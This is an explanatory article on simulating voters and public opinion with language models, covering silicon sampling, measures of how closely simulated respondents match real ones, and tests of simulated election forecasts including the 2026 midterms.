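# Simulating voters and public opinion with language models

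## How a language model is turned into a sample of voters

To simulate public opinion with a language model, researchers describe a person to the model, ask it a survey question, and record the answer it gives in that role. They repeat this with hundreds or thousands of descriptions and tabulate the answers as they would a poll. Each description is called a persona, and the set of answers a model gives under one persona is called a simulated respondent, or in some sources a "synthetic" or "silicon" respondent. Much of the work on this method goes back to *Out of One, Many* by Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022; journal version 2023), which tested OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3.

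Asking a model instead of people mainly saves a campaign or researcher time and money. According to AP-NORC's *July 2026 Methodology* (2026), the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC used a standing panel of households for one national poll, paid each participant a small amount and interviewed for five days. They completed 1,165 interviews, with a cumulative response rate of 7.4 percent. By contrast, Argyle, Busby and colleagues report in their *Supplementary Materials* that 15,626 simulated vote choices from GPT-3 cost $75.

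Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) describes Republican operatives who poll simulated voters and test advertisements on them through a company named Aaru. They call the service much faster and cheaper than ordinary polling. Simulated focus groups offer similar savings. *Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a real focus group typically seats six to ten people for up to two hours, and that a party needs several for each kind of voter it wants to understand. A simulated group takes a fraction of that time, but the paper warns that a party faction could keep commissioning runs until one gave the result it wanted.

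Modelling a society also matters to people who study the risks of AI. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists "political strategy" among the dangerous capabilities that developers should test for. It defines this as the ability to do the social modelling and planning needed to gain and exercise political influence, including in situations with many actors and a rich social context. Its example is a high score in forecasting competitions on world affairs or political negotiations. Simulating voters is a kind of social modelling in this sense.

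### From next words to answers

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. After "Can you come", "home" is much more likely than "bananas", but after "Can you eat", "bananas" is more likely. To write a passage, the model draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

A persona, like the word "eat", is earlier text that shifts the probabilities of what follows. Argyle and colleagues wrote their personas, which they called backstories, in the first person and ended them with an unfinished sentence such as "In the 2016 presidential election, I voted for". When the backstory described a white, churchgoing, 29-year-old strong Republican from Louisiana, GPT-3 gave Trump a probability of 96 percent and Clinton 4 percent. For a Black, churchgoing, 58-year-old strong Democrat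 from New York, it gave Trump 10 percent and Clinton 90 percent. For a moderate from Texas who leaned Republican, it gave Trump 75 percent and Clinton 25 percent.

Argyle and colleagues argued from this behaviour that a model trained on the writing of very different people contains many biases, whereas most discussions had treated bias in language models as a single thing that developers should remove. They also argued that the right persona can bring out the bias of a given group. They called how well a model does this its algorithmic fidelity, meaning the degree to which the links between ideas, attitudes and social background in its output match those in human groups.

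### Drawing the sample and correcting its weights

Even a model with perfect fidelity would give a bad poll if nobody controlled which personas it was given. The people who write on the internet are not a cross-section of voters, and a prompt without a persona produces answers from an unknown mixture of them. Argyle and colleagues proposed silicon sampling to correct this. For a question about voting, the method has four steps.

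1. Take the respondents of a representative survey. Argyle and colleagues used the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic election survey. Turn each respondent's recorded race, gender, age, party and so on into a few sentences.
2. Put these sentences in the prompt, followed by the question or the unfinished sentence.
3. Read off the probability of each answer. For 2016, the team added up the probabilities of "Trump", "Donald", "Republican" and "conservative" in all their spellings, did the same for Clinton, ignored every other word, and rescaled the two sums so that they made 1.
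4. Average the probabilities over all personas.

In symbols, with V for the vote and B for the background that a persona describes:

P(V) = Σ_B P(V | B) · P(B)

The model supplies P(V | B), the probability of a vote given a background, and the survey supplies P(B), the share of people who have that background. Pollsters use the same arithmetic in poststratification, where they estimate an answer for each small group and weight it by the group's true size. Here, the model replaces the interviews within each group.

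An invented electorate shows what the correction does.

| Group | Share of voters | Share of people reflected in the training text | Probability of a Republican vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 30% | 20% | 0.95 |
| Democrats | 30% | 50% | 0.05 |
| Independents | 40% | 30% | 0.50 |

The Republican share is 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 36.5 percent when the groups are weighted by the training text, and 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.05 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 50 percent when they are weighted by the real electorate. The model's estimates for each group were correct, so the 13.5-point error came entirely from the mix of groups in the training text.

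If the model wrongly gives independents a probability of 0.40, the corrected share falls to 46 percent. Reweighting cannot fix this error, because the weights are already correct and the error is in P(V | B). If each persona were also rounded to its likelier candidate before adding up, all independents would count as Democratic voters and the Republican share would drop further, to 30 percent. Errors can also cancel. A model that gave Republicans 0.85 and Democrats 0.15 but had independents right would still produce a total of exactly 50 percent, so a correct total is weak evidence that the group estimates are correct.

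P(B), the other half of the formula, comes from a survey of people, so the cheap simulated poll depends on an expensive human one and has the same gaps. *Random Silicon Sampling* (2024) reduced this dependence by drawing each trait separately from population totals, which requires no individual records. But age, party and ideology are correlated in real life, so some of the resulting people are improbable, as Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) note in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*.

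### The three GPT-3 studies

GPT-3 is long out of date, and its results are of interest now as the founding test of the method. Argyle and colleagues set four criteria that a model should meet before anyone uses it in place of respondents:

- Readers cannot tell its answers from human ones (the "social science Turing test").
- Readers can infer the persona from the answers (backward continuity).
- The answers follow naturally from the persona in form, tone and content (forward continuity).
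- The answers show the same relationships between ideas, demographics and behaviour as comparable human data (pattern correspondence).

They set no numerical thresholds, arguing that the right statistic depends on the data, and instead asked for repeated support across measures and groups. This is reasonable for a new field, but it also means that no single bad result counts as a failure.

The first study used an earlier survey that had asked Americans for four words describing Republicans and four describing Democrats. The team built a persona for each of 2,107 participants, had GPT-3 complete the same lists, and paid 2,873 people to judge the 7,675 human and simulated lists without knowing which was which. The judges thought humans had written 61.7 percent of the human lists and 61.2 percent of GPT-3's, a difference well within chance. They also guessed whether the writer was a Republican,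 Democrat or independent, and were right for 59.5 percent of the human lists and 52.2 percent of the simulated ones. Both figures are far above the 33 percent expected from random guessing, but the gap between them is statistically significant, so GPT-3's lists revealed less about the writer's politics. Passing as human was the easier test, because four words give a judge little to go on.

The vote study is closer to polling. It gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of ANES respondents from three elections and compared the model's output with the votes those people had reported. The vote shares below count only votes for the two main parties.

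| Election | Republican share, GPT-3 | Republican share, ANES | Tetrachoric correlation | Agreement, all respondents | Agreement, pure independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 0.391 | 0.404 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| 2016 | 0.432 | 0.477 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| 2020 | 0.472 | 0.412 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.53 |

Agreement is the share of respondents who reported voting for the candidate to whom GPT-3 gave the higher probability. The tetrachoric correlation treats each two-way choice as reflecting a voter's hidden position on a continuous scale from firmly Democratic to firmly Republican. The recorded vote shows only which side of a cut-off the voter falls on. Assuming that positions on the hidden human and model scales are both normally distributed, the statistic estimates how strongly the two correlate.

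A value of 0.90 therefore means that about 86 percent of the votes match, not 90 percent, if both scales are cut exactly in the middle. In that case, a correlation of r corresponds to an agreement of 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, so the two sides agree half the time even at r = 0. The observed agreement in 2012 was 85 percent, which means GPT-3 picked the wrong candidate for about one respondent in seven.

Agreement can also make a model look better than it is. Among Black respondents in 2012 it reached 97 percent, but nearly all of them voted for Obama, so a rule that predicted Obama for everyone would have done about as well. Cohen's kappa, which discounts matches expected by chance, was only 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

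The last study asked whether GPT-3 reproduced the links between survey answers. The team wrote each 2016 respondent's answers up as an interview, left out one of twelve items, had GPT-3 fill it in, and repeated this for every item. They then measured how closely each pair of items went together, using Cramér's V:

V = √( χ² / (n · (k − 1)) )

Here n is the number of respondents, k is the number of answer options on the question with fewer options, and χ² measures how far the table of joint answers differs from what we would expect if the two questions were unrelated. V is 0 when the answer to one question gives no information about the answer to the other, and 1 when one answer fully determines the other. Across all pairs, the human and simulated values of V differed by 0.026 on average.

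Overestimates and underestimates cancel out in that average. Argyle and colleagues report that the differences had a standard deviation of 0.067 and ranged from −0.17 to 0.24. A typical miss was therefore about 0.07, while most of the human values lie below 0.25. The link between political interest and talking about politics was 0.40 among people and 0.16 when GPT-3 filled in the answer about talking. For ideology and churchgoing, the figures were 0.28 and 0.07. The order of the links was broadly the same in both sets, with those among party, ideology and vote the strongest, but several were much too weak in GPT-3's data.

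The simulated answers in this study also had the wrong marginal distributions, meaning the share of people giving each answer to a single question. About 80 percent of the simulated respondents were male, compared with half of the real ones, and hardly any held a graduate degree. Roughly half of the simulated voters chose "someone else" over Clinton or Trump, compared with a tenth of the real ones. The same model had produced a plausible result for the same election in the vote study, where the procedure discarded every answer except the two main candidates. The way a researcher lets the model answer can evidently affect the results as much as what the model has learned.

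### Party, independents and the 2020 election

The personas in the vote study included party identification and ideology. In the United States these come close to revealing how a person votes, so a model can score well on most of the electorate by predicting that strong Republicans vote Republican. Agreement for strong partisans was 97 percent in all three years. For weak partisans it was 74 percent in 2012 and 2016, and 82 percent in 2020.

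Argyle and colleagues removed items from the 2016 personas and reran the predictions to see which items GPT-3 relied on. Party was the most informative, and ideology could partly substitute for it. With both removed, the eight remaining items together still predicted the vote better than any one of them alone, which supports the claim that GPT-3 combined several facts about a person. Including a few items, such as the respondent's state, made the predictions slightly worse.

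Later work on newer models found a similar pattern. Chapala and colleagues compared simulated and real answers to ten ANES questions on topics such as climate change, refugees and gun regulation, using a divergence that is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. The divergence was 0.090 with a full persona, 0.098 without ideology, 0.186 without ideology and party, and 0.265 with no persona. Removing ideology and party thus eliminated more than half of the persona's benefit. *ElectionSim* (2024) likewise found that removing party hurt accuracy most on questions about voting.

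Relying heavily on party distorts a simulated sample even where party predicts votes well. In *Random Silicon Sampling*, which used GPT-3.5, 99.96 percent of the simulated Democrats voted for Biden and 99.22 percent of the simulated Republicans voted for Trump. Real partisans defect more often than that, and a campaign looking for persuadable members of the other party would find almost none in such a sample.

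GPT-3 predicted votes poorly when the party label gave no direction. Among pure independents, who lean to neither party, its answers matched the reported vote 59, 62 and 53 percent of the time in the three elections, and the tetrachoric correlation in 2020 was 0.02, or almost no association. Argyle and colleagues answer that political scientists also find this group the hardest to predict, since its members are torn between the parties, know less about politics and vote less. That is a fair defence of the model, but it is less help to a user, because campaigns most want to learn about undecided voters, and in the invented electorate above, reweighting could not correct an error among independents.

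GPT-3's training data ended in 2019, so only the last of the three elections, in 2020, came after it. The model's estimate of the Republican share was also least accurate that year, at 6.0 points too high, compared with 1.3 and 4.5 points too low in the earlier years. Yet the model matched individual respondents' votes best in 2020, probably because party had become an even better guide to how people voted. One election is not enough to show that the missing training data caused the larger error. The 2020 prompt also differed, since it named the two candidates, and the personas lacked the respondent's state and feelings about the flag.

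Trump supporters were less likely to take part in the 2020 ANES, the human benchmark for that year, according to an analysis cited by Verasight, a survey company. GPT-3's personas came from the same ANES respondents, so a model that was right about them would have returned 0.412. GPT-3's 0.472 is therefore an error, even though it is close to Trump's real share of the two-party vote, about 0.477. A proper out-of-sample test needs more than one contest and results that the model could not have seen in training. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* is one such test, covering 14 Senate races, and its simulated samples missed by more than polling averages did.

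Argyle and colleagues respond to complaints about individual errors by saying that they claim accuracy only for groups, never for a particular person. Two draws from the same distribution will often differ, so a mismatch between one respondent and the corresponding simulated one proves little. This reply is right for the interview study, where GPT-3 drew its answers at random. It does not apply when a group's average is wrong or when the links between answers are too weak across a whole sample. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, later found that simulated samples leave many real people without a close counterpart.

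Argyle and colleagues recommended that researchers use simulated respondents to try out question wordings and look for promising relationships before paying for human ones, which is also a narrower use than replacing polls. They warned that the fidelity that makes this possible could also be used for manipulation. They added that someone must first establish a model's fidelity for the topic at hand, which requires surveying real people on that topic.

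## How closely simulated respondents resemble real ones

A simulated sample can resemble a real one in four ways: its averages can match, its answers can vary as much, its answers to different questions can be correlated in the same way, and each simulated respondent can answer like the particular person it portrays. A sample that matches in one way may not match in the others. As an invented example, suppose four people rate two politicians from 0 to 100, and three models simulate them.

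| | Person A | Person B | Person C | Person D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real ratings | 20, 20 | 40, 40 | 60, 60 | 80, 80 |
| Model 1 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| Model 2 | 20, 80 | 40, 60 | 60, 40 | 80, 20 |
| Model 3 | 80, 80 | 60, 60 | 40, 40 | 20, 20 |

All three models give both politicians the correct average rating of 50. Model 1 does not reproduce the spread of ratings. Model 2 does, but it wrongly has people who like one politician dislike the other. Model 3 gets the averages, the spread and the link between the two ratings right, but is wrong about every person. A model can also be right about most people and wrong about the public as a whole. If 70 percent of people support a policy, a model that always answers "support" is right about 70 percent of them but puts public support at 100 percent.

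### Close averages, too little variation

A team of political scientists published the first major critique of silicon sampling in 2024. They had ChatGPT 3.5 play 7,530 ANES respondents from 2016 and 2020, 30 times each, and rate social and political groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The team considered this an easy test because the personas included party and ideology, and both surveys took place before the model's training data ended.

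The simulated averages were close to the human ones. Each fell within one standard deviation, though that is a loose standard because one standard deviation is about 20 points here. The model also ranked the groups in largely the right order. The errors were larger when the team separated respondents by party. Simulated Democrats liked liberals more and conservatives less than real Democrats do, and simulated Republicans were too extreme in a similar way. These differences were often 10 or 20 points. Anyone relying on these data would have thought Americans were more hostile to one another than they are.

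The simulated ratings also varied too little, a fault known as variance compression. The team worked out what this would cost a researcher who used simulated respondents to plan a real survey. Suppose the survey is meant to show whether partisans' preference for their own party over the other has grown since 2012, when it averaged 47.4 points. The number of people needed is roughly

n ≈ (1.96 + 2.33)² · (σ / δ)²

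where δ is the growth in the preference and σ is its standard deviation across people. The two constants stand for a 5 percent significance level and a 99 percent chance of detecting a real change. In the human data δ was 7.8 and σ was 31.4, which gives about 300 people. In ChatGPT's data δ was 12.5 and σ was 16.1, and the team's own calculation gave 33 people. The small spread accounts for a factor of almost four in this difference, and the exaggerated preference for a factor of about two and a half. A researcher who trusted the simulation and interviewed 33 real partisans would have less than a one-in-three chance of detecting the change.

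The simulated respondents reproduced the links between traits and opinions less accurately than they reproduced average ratings. The team estimated how much each trait, such as age, education or party, shifts a rating when the others stay the same. In 48 percent of cases the simulated estimate differed significantly from the human one, and in 32 percent of those it had the opposite sign. About 15 percent of all the simulated estimates would have misled a researcher about the direction of a relationship.

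Variance compression persists in much newer models. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) had GPT-5.4 play 2,012 Singaporean survey respondents and answer questions on immigration and ethics. The standard deviation of the simulated answers was only about 24 percent of that of the human answers. On seven of the ethical questions, including those on theft, bribery and benefits fraud, nearly all the simulated respondents chose "never justifiable". The personas included 14 demographic facts but no political views, which probably made the answers more uniform.

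### Predicting particular people

People who share an age, a race and a party still disagree about much, so a short persona limits how well any model can predict one person's views. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, tested how much a fuller account of the person improves a model's predictions. Their November 2026 revision is the most thorough evidence available on this question.

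The team recruited 1,052 American adults, and an AI voice interviewer interviewed each of them for about two hours about their lives and views. The participants then completed the core of the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running academic survey, along with a personality test, five economic games played for real money and five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. Claude Opus 5.5 received one or more of these records for each person and predicted answers the team had withheld.

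| How the GSS answers were predicted | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% |
| Always the sample's commonest answer | 59.3% |
| Claude, with a paragraph the person wrote | 59.7% |
| Claude, with demographics | 60.4% |
| Claude, with other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Claude, with the interview | 69.4% |
| Claude, with interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Fine-tuned open model, with interview and survey answers | 75.2% |
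| The same people, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Demographics predicted people's answers barely better than always guessing the most common answer. They closed about 5 percent of the gap between that guess and people's own consistency, while the interview and survey together closed 67 percent. Fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of the task, raised this to 79 percent for Qwen3.5-27B, a model with downloadable weights. But Qwen was trained on other participants' answers to the same questions it had to predict, so its result does not carry over to a question that nobody has yet asked. The same training with demographics alone reached only 62.2 percent accuracy.

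The 2024 version of the study became known for an accuracy of "85 percent". As Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) explain in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, the team calculated this number by dividing the simulations' accuracy by the participants' own consistency. This ratio fairly allows for people who change their answers, but it makes weak predictions look strong. On the new data, always guessing the most common answer would score 75 percent by this measure.

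Park and colleagues also had the model answer as a generic respondent, with no information about the person. Simulations that used demographics matched this generic respondent 75 percent of the time and the real person 61 percent. Simulations that used interviews and surveys matched the generic respondent 64 percent of the time and the real person 73 percent.

Part of the improvement came from looking up answers in the interview transcripts. The team had removed GSS questions that overlapped with the interview, but the transcripts still contained the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions and evidence for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no workplace supervisor. Interviews much shorter than two hours may be enough, since accuracy was still 67.1 percent after the team deleted a random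 80 percent of each transcript. But the team paid each participant $60, an expense that makes sense only if the simulations are used to answer many later questions.

### Eight distortions

Simulations that predict individuals better do not necessarily form a better sample, so Park and colleagues also measured eight distortions that earlier research had found in simulated samples. The table shows the value of each one for real participants, for simulations based on demographics, and for simulations based on both interviews and surveys.

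| Distortion | Measure | People | Demographics | Interview and survey | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased averages | Average error, in human standard deviations | 0 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 50% |
| Compressed variance | Standard deviation relative to people's | 1 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 57% |
| Wrong mix of answers | Average distance between the two distributions, in answer steps | 0 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 49% |
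| Over-correlated answers | Average correlation between two questions | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 60% |
| Collapse onto one dimension | Share of all variation that a single underlying scale explains | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 64% |
| Ideological sorting | Average correlation between an attitude and ideology | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 60% |
| Inflated experimental effects | Size relative to effects among people | 1 | 8.2 | 4.9 | 46% |
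| Hyper-rationality | Closeness to the choices that earn the most in economic games | 0.013 | 0.042 | 0.043 | −4% |

The last column compares how far each kind of simulation is from the human value. The richer data cut the shortfall in variance from 0.30 to 0.13, closing 57 percent of the gap. The median share of the gap closed across all eight distortions was 53.5 percent, and the fine-tuned model reached 69.3 percent.

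The simulations still make considerable errors that these medians don't show. In the best simulations from Claude, answers to two questions correlated almost twice as strongly as they do among real people. A strategist relying on them would think opinions follow ideology far more closely than they do, and would underestimate how many voters combine views from both sides.

Hyper-rationality did not shrink. In the economic games, Claude's choices were still closer than people's to the ones that earn the most, and none of its simulations predicted a participant's choices better than the average choice did. Fine-tuning removed this error but made simulated players contribute too much. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people profess but not how they act when money is at stake.

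A newer model can distort responses more than an older one. With demographic personas, GPT-4o showed little of the variance compression found in the newer Claude Opus 5.5. Five members of the research team have stakes in companies that simulate people with AI. They designed the study and collected the data before those companies existed, but revised the paper afterwards.

### Whole respondents

Correct answer shares on every question, and even correct correlations between pairs of questions, do not ensure that the simulated respondents resemble people. Kumagae and Kaneko therefore compared complete sets of answers. They treated each respondent's answers to 100 questions as one point, and measured the distance between two points as the average difference across the questions. For each real person they then found the nearest simulated respondent. Their measure, the respondent coverage gap (RCG),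 is

RCG = d₉₅(H → G) / d₉₅(H → H)

H is the human sample and G is a simulated sample of the same size. The numerator is the 95th percentile of the distances from each real person to the nearest simulated respondent. The denominator is the same percentile for distances to the nearest other real person. A second sample of real people scores about 1, and a higher value means that some kinds of people have no close counterpart in the simulation.

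Kumagae and Kaneko compared six models with statistical baselines on the American part of the World Values Survey and on the 2024 ANES. The simplest baseline draws each answer independently from the distribution of human answers to that question, so a simulated person's view on abortion is unrelated to their view on guns. A stronger baseline, the Gaussian copula, also reproduces the correlation between every pair of questions.

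| Source of the simulated sample | RCG, World Values Survey | RCG, ANES |
|---|---|---|
| Six language models | 1.199–1.275 | 1.277–1.370 |
| The same models, with answer shares corrected | 1.126–1.150 | 1.178–1.232 |
| Independent draws from human marginals | 1.158 | 1.250 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.041 | 1.091 |

The second row of the table largely explains why the models did worse than independent draws, which ignore how opinions fit together. Independent draws copy the share of people giving each answer, including the unusual ones, from the human data, whereas the models had those shares wrong. Once Kumagae and Kaneko corrected them, all six models did better than independent draws, which suggests that the models do reproduce some of the real links between answers. None came as close to the human data as the copula.

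Llama-3.3-70B produced respondents who resembled typical people, and less typical people in the human sample had no simulated match. On the ANES, Qwen3.5-9B produced many respondents who resembled nobody in the human sample.

The comparison favors the baselines because they were fitted to the same human answers used to score them, and because most of the six models were small or cheap. The baselines show what is possible for someone who already has the survey, and cannot replace a simulation of questions that nobody has asked. Larger models, more reasoning and a prompt containing all of a respondent's earlier answers generally narrowed the gap. A few combinations matched or slightly beat independent draws, but no setting beat the copula.

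### Alignment training, prompts and updates

Some of these errors may come from the training that turns a language model into an assistant. This alignment training comes after the model has learned from human text. It rewards helpful, honest and harmless answers, which makes the model more likely to give the answers that human raters prefer. Developers want this in an assistant, but it can make a simulation less accurate when the simulation needs the full range of opinion. GPT-3, which Argyle and colleagues used, had received little such training.

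In *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research*, Lyman, Hepner and colleagues (2025) compared six open models before and after alignment. They gave each model personas who liked, disliked or felt neutral about some group, and asked for each persona's opinion. With identical prompts, about 1 percent of the unaligned models' answers contained moral commentary, compared with about 40 percent of the aligned models'. A third of the personas disliked the group, and about a third of the unaligned models' answers were negative. Only 9 percent of the aligned models' answers were negative, even after an instruction not to editorialise.

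The aligned models did better in other respects when Lyman and colleagues repeated a task from Argyle and colleagues' first study, which was to describe Republicans and Democrats in four words. The aligned models followed the instructions more reliably, and their lists usually revealed the writer's party about as clearly as human lists do. But their lists were too positive and not extreme enough. Real respondents described Republicans more negatively than Democrats, and alignment greatly reduced that difference. Lyman and colleagues conclude that neither kind of model is always better, and that researchers should test candidate models on their own task.

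Small changes to a prompt can also affect the results. In an unfinished draft covering 18 models and 30 policy questions, Shor and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the same facts about 200 people, with the same wording, in 100 random orders. The highest and lowest estimates of support for a policy differed by 6 to 20 points, depending on the question, though the standard deviation across the 100 runs was usually about 2 points.

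Users can't control the changes a company makes to its model. The 2024 critique compared responses to the same prompt from April and July 2023, before and after OpenAI updated ChatGPT 3.5. The July ratings were less extreme at both the cold and warm ends. A campaign using such a tool to track voters' views could mistake the effect of a model update for a change in public opinion.

### Groups, topics and countries

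In Shor and colleagues' data, GPT-3.5's estimates of support for a policy missed by an average of 10 points for the whole sample, but by 17 points for independents, 18 for Democrats and 30 for Republicans. They also argue in the draft that models do especially badly on rare groups such as Black Republicans. Their GPT-3.5 figures give that example little support. The error was 27 points for Black Republicans and 29 for white Republicans, so it depended much more on party than on how rare the group was.

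*Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), from the Pew Research Center, reports that "digital twins", simulated respondents modelled on particular people, estimate the public mood poorly and are especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults. Smith's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026) finds that the twins also exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal. Richer data may help. In Park and colleagues' study, the accuracy gap between the best- and worst-predicted ideological groups was 7.9 points when the simulations used demographics and 5.2 points when they used interviews and surveys. The same groups also differ by 5.2 points in how consistently they repeat their own answers.

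Accuracy also varies by topic. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, by Morris, Leff and Enns, reports experiments for Verasight, a survey company with a commercial interest in the answer. A system called THESEUS came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Trump and within 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in Congress, but it missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. The models' training data probably includes many polls about Trump, so accuracy on such questions is weak evidence of accuracy on the unfamiliar ones for which a campaign would most want a simulation.

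Results outside the United States are similarly uneven. In Singapore, Lam and colleagues' simulated averages differed from the real ones by about 0.4 standard deviations. In Chile, *Emulating Public Opinion* (González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas, 2025) found accuracy above 90 percent on questions about trust in institutions, but accuracy varied widely between questions. Simulated answers matched real ones best for people aged 45 to 59.

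## How well simulations predict elections and reactions to messages

A political strategist needs to predict how people will vote and how a particular message would change their votes or opinions. A simulation can be good at one and poor at the other, so researchers test them separately. An election gives a clear result to test against, provided that result was not in the model's training data.

### Why a past election is a weak test

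A new language model's training data usually include the results of earlier elections, along with polls and news coverage. If such a model simulates Ohio's voters in 2024 and gets the statewide total right, its personas may resemble Ohioans, or it may have learned the result from news articles. A researcher can't determine which from the total alone. Verasight raises this objection to most earlier tests of simulated opinion.

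Future elections are also harder to predict because voters react to candidates and events that the training data do not cover. *AI polls are fake polls* argues that silicon sampling, unlike a poll, gathers no new data about what people think and is only a model. *PoSSUM* (2025) requires a simulated sample to contain more information than the data used to build it. During the 2024 presidential campaign, it used a language model to read the posts of real social media users. Giving personas recent news also adds information, so the objection applies most strongly to simulations that use only demographic descriptions.

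### Two forecasts of the 2026 midterms

Verasight tested simulated voters on Senate races that had not yet happened. The team built a table of 21 million population cells, matched it to the 2024 election results and to the Pew Research Center's 2026 figures on party identification, and drew 1,000 personas for each of 14 states with competitive races. It used OpenAI's GPT-6-sol to estimate each persona's probability of voting for each candidate. The team froze the forecasts five weeks before election day and compared them with polling averages from the same date.

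The main measure was the root-mean-square error (RMSE) in the margin between the two leading parties. To calculate it, one squares the error in each race, averages the squares and takes the square root, so large misses count heavily. An error of 8 points in the margin corresponds to 4 points in each party's share. The RMSE combines two kinds of error:

RMSE² = (average lean)² + (spread of errors around that lean)²

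| | Simulated samples | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE, in points | 8.3 | 6.4 |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Spread around the lean, from the formula | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| Winners called, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

About two-thirds of the difference in squared error comes from the simulation's larger lean. Without that lean, the simulation would have been only slightly worse than the polls at predicting how the races differed. But nobody could have subtracted it beforehand, because nobody knew its size or direction. Part of the lean may have come from simulated voters mostly repeating their choices from 2024, when Trump won, and so missing some of the later swing to the Democrats.

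The team also compared its simulated groups with CNN's Voter Poll. The simulation usually got the direction of demographic divides right, with a correlation of 0.79, but underestimated their size. Pew's digital twins had exaggerated such divides, so simulations can err in either direction. The team's simulation had its largest errors among young voters, independents and people who had not voted in 2024, few of whom are firmly loyal to a party.

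This is useful but limited evidence against replacing polls with simulations. It covers only fourteen races, all affected by the same national swing, and the two methods differed by only one correct winner. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it benefits when simulations do badly. It also used preliminary returns from November 5. The Democratic lead in the national House vote later grew from 13.5 points (Political Wire, *Democrats Beat Republicans by 13.5% in House Vote*, 2026) to 14.2 points (Political Wire, *Democrats’ National Lead Keeps Growing*, 2026). If the Senate counts moved the same way, both the simulation and the polls leaned further towards Republicans than the table shows.

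A simulation of the House elections erred in the opposite direction. In *Polling Without People*, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) gave their personas biographies, memories of important events and, for some, recent news. Each persona then answered questions about turnout and candidate choice in stages modelled on how people answer surveys. The team turned one week of answers into national and district estimates using poststratification and multilevel regression, which estimates each small group's vote partly from similar groups.

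The simulation put Democrats 18.7 points ahead, ten points more than the polling average of 8.7. Jonaitis and colleagues describe a persistent leftward bias and say that their comparisons do not establish predictive accuracy. In the December count, however, Democrats led by 14.2 points. The simulation was therefore slightly closer than the polling average, overstating the lead by 4.5 points while the polls understated it by 5.5.

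One national total is too little evidence to prefer the simulation. Adding biographies, memories and news to personas that had only demographics moved the estimate towards Democrats. This brought it closer to the polls, but the final estimate favoured Democrats more than the election result did, so the additions may have moved it too far. Personas that received news favoured Democrats more than those that did not, though with substantial uncertainty.

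A campaign can't apply one fixed correction for "AI bias", because the two simulations leaned in opposite directions in the same year. Verasight's leaned Republican and Jonaitis and colleagues' leaned Democratic, with different models, personas and procedures. Forecasts can also be biased when a model is asked for them directly, without personas. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) examined daily predictions from nine model set-ups during the 2024 campaign. All nine overestimated how favourably voters saw Kamala Harris. The median prediction was about 60 percent, roughly 10 to 15 points above the polls, and internet access did not reliably correct the overestimate.

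Conventional forecasters correctly favored Democrats to win the House, giving them an 84 to 98 percent chance, as Morris reports in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* (2026). Morris, who co-wrote the Verasight test, runs one of these forecasts. Democrats won at least 258 seats, according to PBS News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026). In such a one-sided election, a forecast can miss the national margin by several points and still be right about the winner.

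### The record of a simulation company

Aaru, the company whose simulated voters Republican operatives have used, reports much closer results. *No people, no problem* (Pam, 2024) quotes a news report that Aaru predicted a Democratic congressional primary in New York within 371 votes. George Latimer won that race by 58.7 to 41.3 percent. *A 21-year-old cofounder's sales pitch to clients* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Aaru came within 2,000 votes of the final count in New York City's mayoral primary. Candidates in a primary share a party, so party labels don't help predict the vote. These forecasts would therefore be impressive if Aaru made them in advance and did not select them from many others.

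Aaru's best argument is that people are bad at predicting their own behaviour. The accounting firm EY spent six months surveying 3,600 people in 30 countries about their wealth, and 82 percent said they would keep their parents' wealth manager after their parents died. Ned Koh, a co-founder of Aaru, told Roytburg that 20 to 30 percent actually do, and that Aaru's simulation, run without access to the survey's results, gave about 40 percent. Koh says Aaru trains on what people do, including election results and purchases, rather than on their survey answers. If that works, a simulation could predict behaviour more accurately than the survey researchers normally use to grade it.

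But these figures come from the company, and Koh did not disclose how the system works. Aaru's 2024 presidential forecast had Harris narrowly winning the Electoral College, and most of the company's predictions were wrong, according to Semafor's *AI polling company defends wrong predictions on the US election* (2024). Co-founder Cameron Fink replied that the result was within the margin of error. That is a reasonable defence of a close forecast, and prominent conventional forecasters had also put Harris slightly ahead. It also means that one close election could hardly have shown that the method is better than polling. A complete list of forecasts, published before the votes, would be more informative than the company's best cases.

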